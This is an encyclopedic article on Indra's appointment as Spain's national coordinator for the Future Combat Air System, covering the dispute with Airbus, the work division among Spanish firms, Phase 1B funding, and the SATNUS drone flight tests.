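# Indra as Spain's national industrial coordinator for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS)

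## Spain's entry into FCAS and the job given to Indra

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS, or SCAF in French and often in Spanish) is a European military programme for a new fighter, drones to accompany it and a network connecting them. France and Germany launched it in 2017 to replace their combat aircraft from about 2040, and Spain joined in 2019. Each government names a company as national industrial coordinator to represent and organise its country's industry in the programme. France chose Dassault, Germany chose Airbus and, in September 2019, Spain chose Indra, an electronics and defence company that did not make aircraft. Airbus, an aircraft maker that had expected the Spanish post, objected publicly. In June 2026 France and Germany dropped the joint fighter. El Periódico's *Gualda defensa que els rescats de la SEPI van salvar 4,2 milions* (2026) describes this as a suspension of the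 programme.

### A fighter and the systems around it

The French Senate report *Rapport d'information sur le système de combat aérien du futur (SCAF)* (Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret, 2020) describes the programme as three nested circles. The fighter is at the centre. The second circle, the Next Generation Weapon System (NGWS), combines the fighter with remote carriers (uncrewed aircraft that fly with it and carry sensors or other equipment) and the combat cloud, the network through which they share data. The outer circle, FCAS proper, adds everything else an air force would connect to the NGWS: France's existing Rafales, German and Spanish Eurofighters, tankers, reconnaissance aircraft, command systems and satellites.

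Strictly speaking, there would be three interoperable FCASs, one for each country, and the countries are jointly developing only the NGWS at their core. The Ministère des Armées makes the same distinction in *SCAF/FCAS, NGF, RC, NGWS*. In practice, people also call the joint programme "FCAS", and Indra's title of FCAS coordinator refers to work on the NGWS.

These things were to be designed together because of what the planners expected to face in 2040. Long-range air defences of the kind Russia exports would have spread, and opponents would have their own stealthy aircraft and swarms of drones. Remote carriers, weighing from a few kilograms to several tonnes, could fly ahead of the fighter to overwhelm the defences by number, act as decoys, jam radars, scout, or fire a missile in its place. An air force can accept losing some of them because nobody is on board. The network would help determine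 which aircraft attacks and which stays back. Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret conclude that military strength would depend less on how good each aircraft is than on how the air force combines them.

They also place most of the novelty in the combat cloud, artificial intelligence and sensors rather than the aircraft. But of the €155 million in the first contract for demonstrators (trial versions that test the riskiest technology), about €90 million was for the fighter and €15 million for the cloud. So an electronics company and an aircraft maker each had grounds to claim a central role in the programme, as both did in Spain.

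The partners divided the work into packages called pillars. Each has one overall lead company, at least one main partner, which ranks above an ordinary subcontractor, and a company leading the work in each of the other countries. The February 2020 contract covered five pillars. Dassault led on the fighter, with Airbus as main partner, and the French company Safran led on the engine, with MTU of Germany. Airbus led on both the remote carriers and the combat cloud. The companies shared the fifth pillar, which used simulation to keep the other four consistent with one another. Pillars for sensors and stealth were to be added later, bringing the total to seven. Indra counts eight because it includes the study of the overall concept.

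Leadership was supposed to go to the "best athlete", the company that had already shown on earlier programmes that it could do the job. The partners wanted to avoid repeating the late deliveries and rising costs of the A400M transport aircraft. Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret admit that the division of work also reflected a political balance. The rule was still awkward for Spain, which joined after France and Germany. Paying a third of the bill would not by itself give Spain a leading role, and its companies needed someone to argue their case against established French and German companies.

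### What Spain signed in 2019

Spain's interest dated from Mariano Rajoy's government, and Pedro Sánchez's government confirmed it after taking office in mid-2018. Spain was then an official observer, according to Forecast International's *Spain Formally Joins Franco-German Future Fighter Initiative* (2019). France had chosen to settle the basis of the partnership with Germany first. By the time Spain entered, the two countries had agreed that France would lead, and their military staffs had written the common list of operational requirements. On 6 February 2019, France and Germany also gave Dassault and Airbus a two-year, €65 million contract for the Joint Concept Study, to determine what the NGWS should consist of.

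Eight days later, on 14 February, the Spanish defence minister, Margarita Robles, signed a letter of intent with Florence Parly of France and Ursula von der Leyen of Germany. Jennings (2019), reporting for the defence magazine Janes, and the French ministry both treat this as Spain's formal entry. The letter was a political commitment to take part. In the same month Spain accepted the requirements document that France and Germany had signed in April 2018, including France's requirement that the fighter be able to land on an aircraft carrier. Neither document gave any Spanish company work.

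The second step was a framework agreement, which the three ministers signed at the Paris Air Show on 17 June. Army Recognition's *Paris Air Show 2019* (2019) calls it "a true legal commitment". The agreement allowed the common studies of the NGWS to start and set the programme's course to 2030. Its effect on Spanish industry was more modest. *La ministra de Defensa firma en el Paris Air Show 2019* (2019), from the Spanish aerospace and defence trade association TEDAE, quotes the ministry as explaining that the agreement allowed formal negotiations to begin on bringing Spanish companies into the concept study and the research packages for the demonstrators. Robles said that Spain would take part in 33% of the technology projects, like its partners.

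That figure was still only an aim. Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret report that a year later Spain had not yet fixed its contribution, though it intended to pay as much as France and Germany. In June 2020 Ángel Olivares, then secretary of state for defence, spoke of an initial €110 million and then €250 million a year, according to Revista Española de Defensa's *Defensa y las empresas españolas del programa NGWS/FCAS firman el protocolo general* (2020).

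On the day of the Paris signing, Dassault and Airbus, which were already in the programme, reached their own industrial agreement and submitted a joint offer for the first demonstrator phase to the French procurement agency, the DGA. Airbus (2019) welcomed Spain warmly, describing the three partners as "Airbus home nations", and its head of military aircraft, Alberto Gutiérrez, called Spain an industrial stronghold for the company's military aircraft. In hindsight, Airbus seems to have assumed that Spain would join through it.

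### Indra and Airbus Spain

Indra had sales of €3.1 billion in 2018. Its defence products were radars, electronic defence, command and control, and mission systems, and Indra (2019) reported more than 6,000 defence staff among some 47,000 employees worldwide. Much of its other business was information technology and consulting. It took part in the Eurofighter, A400M, NH90 helicopter and Meteor missile programmes. Meta-Defense's *Spain prefers Indra to Airbus DS for its participation in the FCAS* (2019) describes Indra's speciality as on-board systems, the equipment installed in aircraft that other companies build.

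The other candidate, Airbus Defence and Space SAU (Airbus Spain), was an aircraft manufacturer. It grew out of CASA, the Spanish aircraft maker that merged with French and German companies in 2000 to form the group now called Airbus. Spain is one of four countries with a Eurofighter assembly line, according to Shephard's *Spain joins France and Germany on new combat fighter* (2019), and the Spanish line belongs to Airbus Spain. The parent group had sales of €63.7 billion in 2018, about twenty times Indra's. Another of the group's subsidiaries, Airbus Defence and Space GmbH, was already coordinator for Germany.

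The Spanish state owns part of both businesses through its industrial holding company, SEPI, but its position in them is very different. SEPI held 18.71% of Indra in 2019. On 22 February 2022 the cabinet authorised it to raise its stake to as much as 28%, and *El Consejo de Ministros autoriza la compra de acciones de Indra* (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2022) lists Indra's role as FCAS coordinator among the reasons. The stake then rose to 27.99%, according to Crónica Económica, and was the same when the Cortes Generales (2026) discussed the company in April 2026, making the state Indra's main shareholder.

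Airbus lists Airbus Spain as a wholly owned subsidiary, so the Spanish state owns a share of it only through the parent company. Spain held about 4% of Airbus in 2019. In June 2026 it held 4.08%, compared with nearly 11% each for France and Germany, according to Zonebourse's *Actionnariat Airbus SE Deutsche Boerse AG* (2026). Even in 2019, the state owned a far larger share of Indra than of Airbus, where it was the smallest of three government shareholders. The large increase in its Indra stake came after Indra's appointment and so cannot explain it.

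### The appointment and its terms

Accounts of the date of Indra's appointment differ by up to two weeks. AFP's *Airbus irked by Spain's choice of fighter jet partner* (2019) places the defence ministry's decision in late August 2019. Indra's press release is dated 5 September, while Shephard's *Spain selects industrial coordinator for FCAS* says the company announced the news on 6 September. Jennings also gives 6 September in *Spain names Indra as national prime-contractor for FCAS*. Meta-Defense says the Spanish authorities announced it on 9 September. A decision in late August and an announcement on 6 September fit most of these accounts.

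Indra undertook to work with Dassault and Airbus, in close collaboration with the Spanish ministry, so that Spanish industry would participate "as actively as possible". Its job was to seek work for Spanish companies, along with the exports, skilled jobs and civil technology that the government hoped would follow. Indra also said it expected the role to raise its own credibility and improve its access to large international programmes. The following June it added that it would represent Spanish industry as a whole while "respecting the independence of the different companies". Part of the job was to keep Spanish companies and research organisations informed. In December 2019 Indra briefed them on the programme and, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *The FCAS will mean a giant leap in competitiveness across Spanish industry* (2019), called on them for transparency and cohesion.

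The role is also technical. According to a joint statement issued when the partners signed the contract for a later phase in December 2022, the three coordinators ensure the overall coherence of the demonstrators, steer the programme and consolidate the work (Airbus, 2022). If Spanish engineers develop a sensor for a fighter that Dassault is designing and a network that Airbus is designing, someone has to make sure that the parts fit together and the schedules align.

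Indra's role as coordinator did not put it in charge of designing the aircraft or leading any other pillar. Dassault led the fighter pillar, with Airbus Spain as a main partner. Indra came to lead the Spanish part of several other pillars through separate appointments, and Indra's *Spanish industry achieves full incorporation into Phase 1A of the NGWS/FCAS program* attributes the choice of all the Spanish leaders to the defence ministry. The Janes headline calling Indra Spain's "prime-contractor" therefore overstates its role, since a prime contractor receives the whole job and hands parts of it to others.

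On 16 June 2020, Indra and five other Spanish companies, including Airbus Spain, signed a protocol with the ministry setting out their responsibilities in the programme. Olivares said he was pleased to have brought competing companies into one agreement. Because the other five had signed with the ministry rather than with Indra, Indra's authority over them rested largely on their cooperation and the ministry's support.

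### From a title to a contract

Indra was Spain's coordinator for almost eleven months before it became a party to the programme's main contracts. The Spanish government had appointed it, but Dassault and Airbus were carrying out the Joint Concept Study under a contract that the DGA had signed before Spain joined. In its results for 2019, Indra still described itself only as Spain's "nominated" co-contractor.

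France and Germany launched Phase 1A, the first demonstrator phase, on 20 February 2020 and split the cost equally. Spain signed a letter of intent to join later. The Ministère des Armées listed Indra and Airbus Spain among the main companies involved, yet Indra only began negotiating its entry into the contracts in March and was still negotiating in June.

At the end of July 2020, Indra signed an amendment that made it a contractor to the Joint Concept Study alongside Dassault and Airbus. The DGA signed for the defence ministries of all three countries. *Indra formally joins FCAS alongside Airbus, Dassault* (Jennings, 2020) dates the announcement to 29 July and treats it as Indra's formal entry into the programme.

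A contract mattered more than the title of coordinator because the study's choices would largely determine which companies had something to sell afterwards. Indra described the study's tasks as defining the capabilities and common architecture of the NGWS, the plan for developing the technology, and the timetable for every later phase. Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret give more concrete examples: the size of the aircraft, the number of decoy drones, and the bandwidth of the data links. A coordinator without a contract has no tasks in that work and no direct line to the customer, so it has to ask Dassault and Airbus to bear its country's interests in mind. Airbus had wanted the coordinator's post for itself.

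Indra still joined late, when the study had been running for nearly eighteen months. The two existing teams, one led by Dassault and the other by Airbus, were due to deliver interim results on about ten possible architectures that summer, and the partners planned to pick the most promising in October. Indra therefore had about three months before the selection, and could then help refine the chosen designs until the first half of 2021. The amendment also made it possible for the other Spanish companies, including Airbus Spain, to join the study after Indra, but they did not fully enter Phase 1A until December 2020.

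## The case for Indra and the case for Airbus

Airbus had good reason to expect the coordinator's post. Airbus Spain was the only company in the country that designed and assembled complete military aircraft, and its parent group was already working on the programme's concept study. The Spanish government saw the parent group as a drawback. The two sides argued in public in the autumn of 2019, though some of the reasoning that people now attribute to the government came from commentators.

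### Airbus's objection

In September 2019 Airbus said in a statement that it was "surprised" not to be selected and warned that decades of growth were at stake. In *Airbus 'Surprised' At Indra's Selection For FCAS Lead*, an article in the trade magazine Aviation Week, Osborne wrote that the company had "lashed out" at the decision.

Guillaume Faury, Airbus's chief executive, then travelled to Spain to persuade the government to reconsider. He made his case in an interview with the online newspaper El Confidencial, which AFP reported on 21 September. He said Airbus "didn't see the decision coming" and argued that Indra produced sensors and equipment but had no capabilities in aeroplanes, drones or satellites. "You don't want someone who makes wheels or computers designing your car," he said.

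Faury also found it "difficult to imagine" anyone joining the design phase without Airbus's expertise. The concept study's choices would shape the later work. An aircraft maker can see early how a change to the airframe will affect the wings, fuel tanks or landing gear, and can ask for the resulting work, while a radar maker would probably need someone else to point out those effects.

The effects of a mistake at this stage could last a long time. Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret expect the system to stay in service from 2040 until 2080 or later. Engineers who miss the design of this fighter may never work on another, and the companies that design an aircraft are well placed to win the contracts for upgrading it. Spain's experienced engineers were at Airbus Spain, and no other Spanish company could replace them if Indra failed to secure design work for them. Airbus presumably meant this when it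 warned about decades of growth.

### The government's answer

Olivares, the secretary of state (AFP mistakenly calls him the minister), replied in El Confidencial the same day. "This is not a circumstantial decision, which can be changed overnight," he said. He added that the ministry would keep insisting that Indra work with Airbus and the rest of the industry.

Olivares also complained that Spain's importance within Airbus was shrinking. After the group's latest restructuring, the management of Airbus Spain had no active role on the executive committee for the first time. AFP adds that since 2015 Airbus had chosen Spain's representative on the board of directors against the government's wishes. Olivares made his complaint while defending the ministry's decision to pass over Airbus, though he does not seem to have said outright that it was the reason. It is still the clearest indication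 from an official of what the ministry had against Airbus.

Indra itself made most of the positive case for its selection. When it announced the appointment, it attributed the choice to its defence systems, its experience of international programmes and its suitability for coordinating and stimulating Spanish industry. It had some evidence for this. Indra was taking part in nine consortia under the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, an EU fund for joint military projects, and coordinated three of the five that Spain led. One of these, on strategic command and control, brought together companies from six countries. Indra had also invested more than €1 billion in research and development over six years.

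Indra called itself the only Spanish firm among the world's hundred largest defence companies, which can be true only if Airbus does not count as Spanish. Much of the dispute depended on whether Airbus counted as Spanish.

Indra's chairman took longer to answer Airbus directly. Osborne reports in *Indra Speaks Out Against Airbus Criticism Over FCAS Lead Decision* that the chairman said Spanish industry would have ended up with "tasks of lower added value" if Airbus had led. He claimed that a group with engineers in several countries would keep the most valuable work outside Spain. His claim was obviously self-interested, and so was Airbus's warning.

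### What commentators added

People often defend the choice of Indra on the grounds that Airbus already coordinated for Germany, so appointing it for Spain would have given one group two of the three seats. This may well have influenced the ministry, but the published argument comes from a commentator, Meta-Defense, which reasoned that a second seat would have strengthened Airbus against Dassault and helped it win more of the aircraft's design.

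That outcome had attractions for Madrid. If Airbus had taken design work from Dassault, some of it could have gone to Airbus's Spanish engineers. Dassault had more to fear from a double seat than Spain did. The argument gives Spain a reason to object only if Airbus would have used its extra weight to benefit Germany, so it depends on Olivares's complaint about Spain's influence inside the group.

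Meta-Defense also argued that electronics suited Spain better than airframes, because Spain would not be able to afford to build a combat aircraft alone, whereas a sensor maker can offer its products to the builders of many aircraft. This is a reasonable industrial strategy, though it gives up much of what Airbus Spain was good at.

The same commentary suggests another reason for Airbus's anger. The negotiated division of work gave Airbus the lead in systems, but it had already had to share this work with Thales, the French electronics company, at France's request. Indra's arrival added another strong competitor. Faury spoke about aircraft, but Airbus also stood to lose work in systems, Indra's own field.

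### Does a coordinator need to build aircraft?

Faury's comparison with a car fits the job badly, because Spain needed a company to coordinate its industry, not to design the fighter. Indra had done this kind of work before and could ask Airbus Spain for advice on airframes.

Indra's experience was on a much smaller scale, however. Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret put the entire budget of the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, which covered projects across the EU, at €500 million. They expected the FCAS demonstrators alone to cost about €4 billion by 2025 or 2026. Indra was also the only one of the three coordinators that did not make aircraft. If Dassault told its partners that it could not safely hand a piece of the fighter to another company, Airbus could judge the claim itself, but Indra would have had to rely on Airbus Spain, whose parent company had its own dispute with Dassault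 over the work.

How much this mattered depended on where the programme's value would lie. The two senators recommended in July 2020 that the combat cloud have the same priority as the aircraft and the engine, and that the partners consolidate Spain's position in sensors. Both recommendations support the choice of a systems company. But they were only recommendations, and most of the money in the first demonstrator contract had gone to the fighter, so Faury was right, at least in the short term, about where most of the work was.

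The "best athlete" rule covered the pillars, not the coordinators, so it does not settle the argument either. Under that rule, Airbus Spain was the best candidate for the fighter pillar, and the ministry chose it to lead the Spanish part of that pillar.

### Could Airbus represent Spain?

Airbus had a serious claim to be Spanish. Like Indra, it had engineers and factories in Spain, and work won for them would have brought the country jobs and skills regardless of who owned the shares. Germany also owned only a minority of Airbus, yet it had entrusted its industry to the group.

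The difference was in how much influence each government had. AFP put the French and German stakes in Airbus at 12% each in 2019, three times Spain's. If Airbus had coordinated for both Germany and Spain and won design work that its engineers in either country could do, it would have been negotiating with itself over where the work went. The executive committee making the final choice would have had no active member from the Spanish management. The decision might still have favored Spain, but the Spanish government would have had little power to insist on it.

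A larger Spanish shareholding in Airbus might have eased that worry, and the idea came up that autumn. Airbus still hoped to displace Indra, but according to Shephard Media's *Spanish shares increase non-starter for Airbus*, it confirmed that it would not offer Spain more than its existing 4% in exchange for a reversal.

Indra was more answerable to the Spanish government than Airbus was, since the state held almost a fifth of it. This shareholding did not make Indra a neutral representative of the other Spanish companies, because the state may want Indra to grow, and it can do so at the expense of Spanish rivals as well as French ones.

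### The conflict of interest

Indra was competing for work in the programme it had agreed to coordinate. Less than three months after its appointment, it asked to lead the electronic warfare part of FCAS across all three countries. Meta-Defense's *Spaniard Indra wants to lead the Electronic Warfare component* (2019) describes the request as predictable and reports that Indra based its claim on leading a European airborne electronic attack project that included Thales and the German company Hensoldt.

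Here Indra's interest and Spain's were the same, because the likely rivals were foreign and a Spanish lead would have been good for both. But when a smaller Spanish company wants the same package as Indra, it has to depend on a competitor to argue its case abroad, and may have to show that competitor its plans.

Bargaining between pillars creates a less obvious problem. A country that pays a third of the cost cannot lead every pillar, so its coordinator has to decide where to seek a larger role and where to concede. Indra could be tempted to accept a smaller part in the airframe in return for a better one in sensors. Revista Española de Defensa reports that by mid-2020 Indra led the Spanish work on sensors, the combat cloud and simulation. For Phase 1B, a later development phase, TEDAE values Indra's contracts at more than €600 million over three years.

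These figures show how much Indra had at stake, but they do not prove that it favoured itself. Indra specialised in radars, electronic warfare and command systems, so a disinterested coordinator would probably have given it much of that work. The ministry also kept some control. It chose the Spanish pillar leaders, and its June 2020 protocol with them came with a confidentiality agreement and the ministry's code of conduct for contractors.

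Airbus would have had the same conflict in reverse. Airbus Spain led the Spanish work on the fighter and on stealth, so as coordinator it could have been tempted to give up sensors to protect the airframe. Dassault also coordinated French industry while leading the fighter pillar. Combining the two jobs was normal in FCAS, and a company with no stake in the programme would hardly have known enough to coordinate it.

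Airbus would have had a further conflict that Indra did not, between its duties to Spain and to Germany. The ministry could supervise a dispute between two Spanish companies, but it had no comparable authority over how Airbus divided work between its Spanish and German arms. The government's argument here seems to repeat its complaint about the board, but it has more force because it concerns who could correct a bad decision.

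### How Airbus's campaign ended

Airbus did not get Indra's appointment reversed and, as far as the public record shows, received no formal concession for giving up. On 12 November 2019, Olivares visited the sites where Indra develops its defence technology and saw its work on the Eurofighter and other programmes. Airbus Spain signed the ministry's protocol the following June, and in July Indra became a contractor to the concept study, which would have made Indra much harder to replace.

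Airbus Spain's place in the programme was confirmed on 9 December 2020, when it was announced as the national contractor for the fighter. Jennings, in *Airbus Spain named national lead for New Generation Fighter*, quotes Airbus as saying that the contract completed Spain's entry "as an equal nation across all FCAS activities". Airbus, which fifteen months earlier had described the choice of Indra as a threat to Spanish industry, was now presenting the result as a success for Spain.

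Airbus does not appear to have campaigned openly for the post again. The Spanish government's account of the three defence ministers' meeting in April 2023, La Moncloa's *Spanish, French and German ministers for Defence in Madrid* (2023), still listed Indra as Spain's coordinator, Airbus's German arm as Germany's, and Airbus Spain as a participant. Indra was still the coordinator when the joint fighter collapsed in June 2026. That week, Airbus, Indra Group, GMV, Grupo Oesia, ITP Aero and Sener signed *Unidos por la seguridad europea*, a declaration of support for the programme.

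Indra and Airbus had also found ways to work together outside FCAS. In December 2025 the defence ministry selected them for an 18-month study of three aircraft for intercepting signals. Airbus (2025) says it will propose the aircraft and study with Indra how to integrate the intelligence systems. This resembles the cooperation Olivares called for in 2019, although here the ministry did not have to make one company represent the other abroad.

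### The two questions that remained

The companies' truce did not settle whether Airbus Spain had lost the aircraft work because Indra was chosen as coordinator. Airbus Spain was appointed Spanish lead for the fighter, so it was not excluded. But a national lead's share of the design work can be large or small, and Dassault led the pillar as a whole. Judging Airbus's warning would require knowing how much design work its Spanish engineers received and whether Airbus could have won them more as coordinator.

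The other disagreement was over whether Indra gave Spain a voice of its own. Indra maintained that it had "an equal position with the other two coordinators". But AFP's June 2026 report on the collapse of the fighter, published by Space War as *Spanish firms ready to build new fighter jet after failed project*, described Airbus as having represented both German and Spanish interests. AFP presented the dispute as one between two companies, even though Indra had been Spain's coordinator for almost seven years. Whether France and Germany shared that view can be judged by how they treated Spain when they had to decide the fighter's future.

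## How the Spanish work was divided, and where SATNUS fits

When the defence ministry and six companies signed their protocol on 16 June 2020, Airbus Spain was the Spanish lead for the fighter and for low observability (stealth), the aircraft work it had feared losing nine months earlier. The value of that work is less clear, and judging by the money, Airbus seems to have had some reason to complain.

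The other signatories were Indra, the engine maker ITP Aero, and three technology companies, GMV, Sener and Tecnobit, which shared the Spanish lead for the remote carriers. The finance, industry and science ministries were also taking part in the project. Revista Española de Defensa reports that the protocol's purpose was to safeguard the industrial assets and skills of the companies and their defence subsidiaries wherever these affected Spain's essential security interests. A special security agreement contained the details. The safeguards presumably mattered most at Airbus Spain, whose parent could move work to another country.

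### Who led each pillar

The table combines the Spanish leads as of June 2020 with the list of contractors that Indra published in 2021, after the three countries agreed on the content of the next phase.

| Pillar | International lead | Spanish lead | Other main partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | Dassault | Airbus Spain | Airbus (Germany) |
| Engine | Safran and MTU, jointly | ITP Aero | None |
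| Remote carriers | Airbus (Germany) | GMV, Sener and Tecnobit, through SATNUS | MBDA |
| Combat cloud | Airbus (Germany) | Indra | Thales |
| Sensors | Indra (Spanish-led) | Indra | Thales, FCMS |
| Low observability | Airbus Spain (Spanish-led) | Airbus Spain | Dassault, Airbus (Germany) |
| Simulation laboratories | Dassault, Airbus (Germany) and Indra, jointly | Indra | None |

The partners added both Spanish-led pillars to the original five. French and German companies already led those five, so Spain's best chance of leading a pillar was in the new ones. In June 2020 Indra was still waiting for the contract amendments that would add sensors.

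Indra's lead on sensors was still a considerable gain. Its main partners there are Thales and FCMS, a consortium of four German companies that includes Hensoldt. Airbus Spain similarly leads on low observability, with Dassault as one of its partners. Jennings reported that Airbus had presented low observability in December 2020 as a job for the wider group, but Indra's list assigns it to the Spanish arm.

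Airbus Spain and its German sister company were the two main partners under Dassault on the fighter. Making Airbus the Spanish coordinator would not have removed Dassault as leader, since France and Germany had settled the leadership before Spain joined.

Airbus Spain lost the work that came with the coordinator's post, including a share in running the simulation laboratories alongside Dassault and Airbus's German arm. If the ministry had chosen Airbus Spain in 2019, it would presumably have done Indra's part of this work. But Indra would have been a strong candidate for the sensors and the combat cloud even without the title.

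### The Phase 1B money

The three coordinators received the contract for Phase 1B, which is meant to prepare flying demonstrators, on 15 December 2022. GMV's *SATNUS signs contract for Phase 1B of its European FCAS defense program* (2022) puts the first 36 months at more than €3 billion and the overall contract at about €8 billion. Revista Española de Defensa's *Boosting the FCAS* (2023) gives the same figure for the first 36 months but uses the €8 billion figure for Phase 1B itself, "through 2028".

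Each country was to pay 33% of the cost, and its industry was to receive an equivalent share of the work. Spain's third comes to a little over €1 billion for the first 36 months. The Spanish government often cited €2.5 billion, which covers a longer period and is close to a third of the €8 billion. Jennings describes this figure in *Spain launches national FCAS concept of use study* as a commitment until the end of the fighter demonstrator phase in 2027.

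The ministry's magazine expected Indra to receive roughly €600 million in contracts, more than half of Spain's third over the same three years. That would leave around €400 million to €500 million for Airbus Spain, ITP Aero and SATNUS together, including all of Airbus Spain's work on the fighter and low observability.

This is a rough estimate, because Indra probably passed some of its money on to subcontractors and the magazine gives no figure for Airbus Spain. But more than half of the first demonstrator contract went to the fighter. If the proportion was at all similar in Phase 1B, Spanish companies had less than a third of the work on the fighter, possibly much less, and reached Spain's 33% national share through other work, mostly in Indra's fields.

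Airbus's warning in 2019 therefore looks partly right, though it is less clear that Indra's appointment was the cause. Dassault had its own reasons to keep the fighter's design work, and Airbus's German arm spent years quarrelling with Dassault over control of the fighter pillar despite having a coordinator's seat.

### The jobs forecast

In 2023 the ministry's magazine forecast that the contract would create more than 1,000 highly qualified jobs in Spain, some 400 of them at Indra. TEDAE specifies that these were direct jobs and that subcontracts and purchases would create others. Indra's share of the jobs is about 40%, lower than its apparent share of the money. That would make sense if Indra was going to spend much of the €600 million at other companies.

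Actual results are much harder to find. The Catalan newspaper Ara asked the defence ministry in June 2026 how much Spain had invested so far, and the ministry did not give a figure. Indra declined to comment on what the loss of the fighter would cost it, according to Ara's *How does Spain affect the breakdown between France and Germany* (2026). The six Spanish companies (Airbus Defence and Space, GMV, Grupo Oesia, Indra, ITP Aero and Sener) were pressing the government for continued contracts that month and would have had good reason to publicise a strong employment figure. In their *Declaración conjunta de posicionamiento estratégico de la industria española*, they promised to create and maintain skilled jobs but did not say how many the programme had created.

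They did say that the Phase 1B contracts had ended or would expire within months. Indra lists FCAS among the businesses that increased its defence orders in 2025, but it is unclear whether the 1,000 jobs ever existed.

The demonstrators' timetable also slipped. In December 2020 the aim was to start flying the fighter demonstrator in the second half of 2026. In July 2023 the Spanish ministry's magazine reported that the first flight demonstrations were expected at the end of the decade. France and Germany have since dropped the joint fighter.

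### The joint office

In June 2023 the ministry and the companies set up a Joint National Office to coordinate Spain's part of the programme. Amparo Valcarce, then secretary of state for defence, chaired its first meeting at Indra's new FCAS premises in Alcobendas, near Madrid. She told the companies that the government's spending had to be matched by a structure that let Spain act "with a single voice in the international arena".

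Indra led the industry side. José Vicente de los Mozos, who had come from the car industry and been Indra's chief executive for about three weeks, took personal charge of the programme. Atalayar's *Indra's new CEO takes the reins of the European FCAS fighter* reports that he put Sebastián Laiseca, from Indra's strategy department, in charge of the joint office. Manuel Rodríguez Cerezo, who had directed Indra's FCAS programme since September 2019, assisted him. Colonel Luis Villar ran the ministry's own programme office, which sent semi-permanent representatives to work with the companies' executives.

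Atalayar calls the joint office "an informal organisation". The office could help the companies agree on a position, but Indra still had no formal power to impose one. The presence of ministry officials probably mattered more, since the ministry was paying. The ministry also gave separate contracts directly to Indra, Airbus Spain, ITP Aero and SATNUS for a national study of how Spain would use the NGWS.

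The arrangement did not reduce Indra's conflict of interest, because Indra provided both the office's building and its head. De los Mozos promised to meet all the other companies in the following months and said they needed to work together on "our model of relationship", which suggests that relations could have been better.

The office also opened rather late. The countries had agreed on the industrial scheme in 2021, and the companies had already been working under the Phase 1B contract for nearly six months. By then the office could do little to change the main division of work, but it could still help the companies carry out their parts and prepare for the next phase.

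Indra was also supposed to bring in organisations that had not worked in defence before. According to Indra, 14 companies, universities and research centres presented 17 projects at an event in Madrid to the national and international bodies overseeing the programme. The projects were a small start, but a more tangible result than a promise to involve the whole of Spanish industry.

### Why three companies formed SATNUS

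The Spanish lead for the remote carriers went to GMV, Sener and Tecnobit (part of Grupo Oesía), rather than to Indra or Airbus Spain. The three companies signed an agreement at the defence ministry on 17 February 2020 to share the role. Jennings, in *Three companies to lead Spain's UAV contribution to FCAS*, describes the agreement as part of an industrial plan that the ministry was coordinating.

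Airbus Spain might have expected this job too, since remote carriers are aircraft and Airbus lists an uncrewed aircraft, SIRTAP, among its programmes. But Airbus's German arm already led the pillar internationally, so appointing Airbus Spain would have raised the same difficulty as making it coordinator. Choosing three other companies avoided that difficulty, whether or not that was the ministry's reason.

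GMV, Sener and Grupo Oesía were each smaller than Airbus, but their skills complemented one another. GMV makes flight-control electronics, mission computers and navigation systems. Sener works on missiles, tactical communications and target drones, and Grupo Oesía supplies avionics, sensors and secure data links. A remote carrier needs all these kinds of equipment.

The three companies worked as a consortium until May 2021, when they formed SATNUS Technologies S.L. (Spanish Alliance of Technologies for NGWS Unmanned Systems). Rafael Orbe of Sener called it "a responsive and efficient vehicle" for integrating Spanish technology, and Manuel Pérez of GMV expected it to help Spanish industry win more and better work. The joint company also allowed Airbus and MBDA, the missile maker that represented France in the pillar, to deal with one Spanish company instead of three.

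SATNUS's three parent companies contributed equal capital, but GMV (2021) reports that they would adjust the division of work in each phase. This let them remain equal owners without each doing a third of every task. Early concept work requires a different mix of skills from test flights, and a fixed split could have given a company work simply because it was owed a share. Under FCAS, each country was supposed to receive work in proportion to its payment, so every division of work raised the question of whether it was fair to each country. SATNUS had more freedom, at least on paper, though its owners still had to agree on each new split.

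SATNUS also coordinates other Spanish participants in the pillar, from small companies to universities. The ministry's armaments directorate, the DGAM, decides which organisations belong to the team. SATNUS's role is a smaller version of Indra's role in the whole programme, with a similar conflict of interest. One of SATNUS's subcontractors, UAV Navigation, belongs to Grupo Oesía.

The three owners also take part in the programme outside SATNUS. GMV, for example, worked on the fighter, combat cloud and sensor pillars, where Airbus Spain or Indra led the Spanish work. A company could lead the Spanish work in one pillar and supply the leader of another.

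Airbus's German arm led the remote carrier pillar, with SATNUS and MBDA as its main partners. SATNUS led only the Spanish activities, although GMV's announcement of the Phase 1B contract describes it as leading "all the activities" of the pillar.

### The flight campaigns

SATNUS's job in Phase 1B was to develop and test technology for the types of remote carrier that had emerged from the concept study. It used a modified target drone, an uncrewed aircraft that armed forces normally use for shooting practice. The Spanish companies could therefore test their systems in flight without first building a finished remote carrier or waiting for Airbus, MBDA and the governments to settle on a final design.

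The first campaign lasted two weeks at the El Arenosillo test centre in Huelva, on the south coast, with support from INTA, Spain's national aerospace institute. GMV's *SATNUS carried out its first flight test campaign for the NGWS/FCAS programme* (2025) dates the announcement to 28 January 2025. The flights mainly showed that the converted drone and its ground controls worked. SATNUS also combined real and simulated aircraft in the same test to prepare for flying several drones together. Jennings's *Spain's SATNUS completes first ‘loyal wingman' flight trials for FCAS/SCAF* gives the same account, based on the consortium's announcement.

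The second campaign took place between that announcement and mid-September 2025. On 15 September, GMV's *SATNUS performs its third NGWS Flight Campaign and advances towards Phase 1B* (2025) reported that the third was complete. It consisted of three flights with one drone and three with two. SATNUS tested four prototypes of a new onboard computer, the Next Generation Autonomy Computer, and checked that the air and ground systems worked together when more than one drone was flying. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SATNUS Completes Third FCAS Flight Campaign* says UAV Navigation played an important part in the coordinated flights.

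The fourth and most ambitious campaign took place in the second half of March 2026. Its nine flights tested software for manned-unmanned teaming, in which uncrewed aircraft cooperate with one another and with a crewed fighter. Up to three real drones and two simulated ones took part. According to GMV's *SATNUS successfully completed the fourth flight demonstration campaign under Pillar 3* (2026), they flew in formation, broke formation, navigated together and changed their mission plans in flight.

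Nearly all of this comes from SATNUS or its owners, who had no reason to dwell on failures. However, officials from the programme's joint project team and from all three countries watched the last three flights, 29 to 31. GMV does not mention a crewed aircraft taking part. SATNUS had therefore shown that several modified target drones could cooperate under Spanish-led software, but not that a remote carrier could fly with a fighter in combat.

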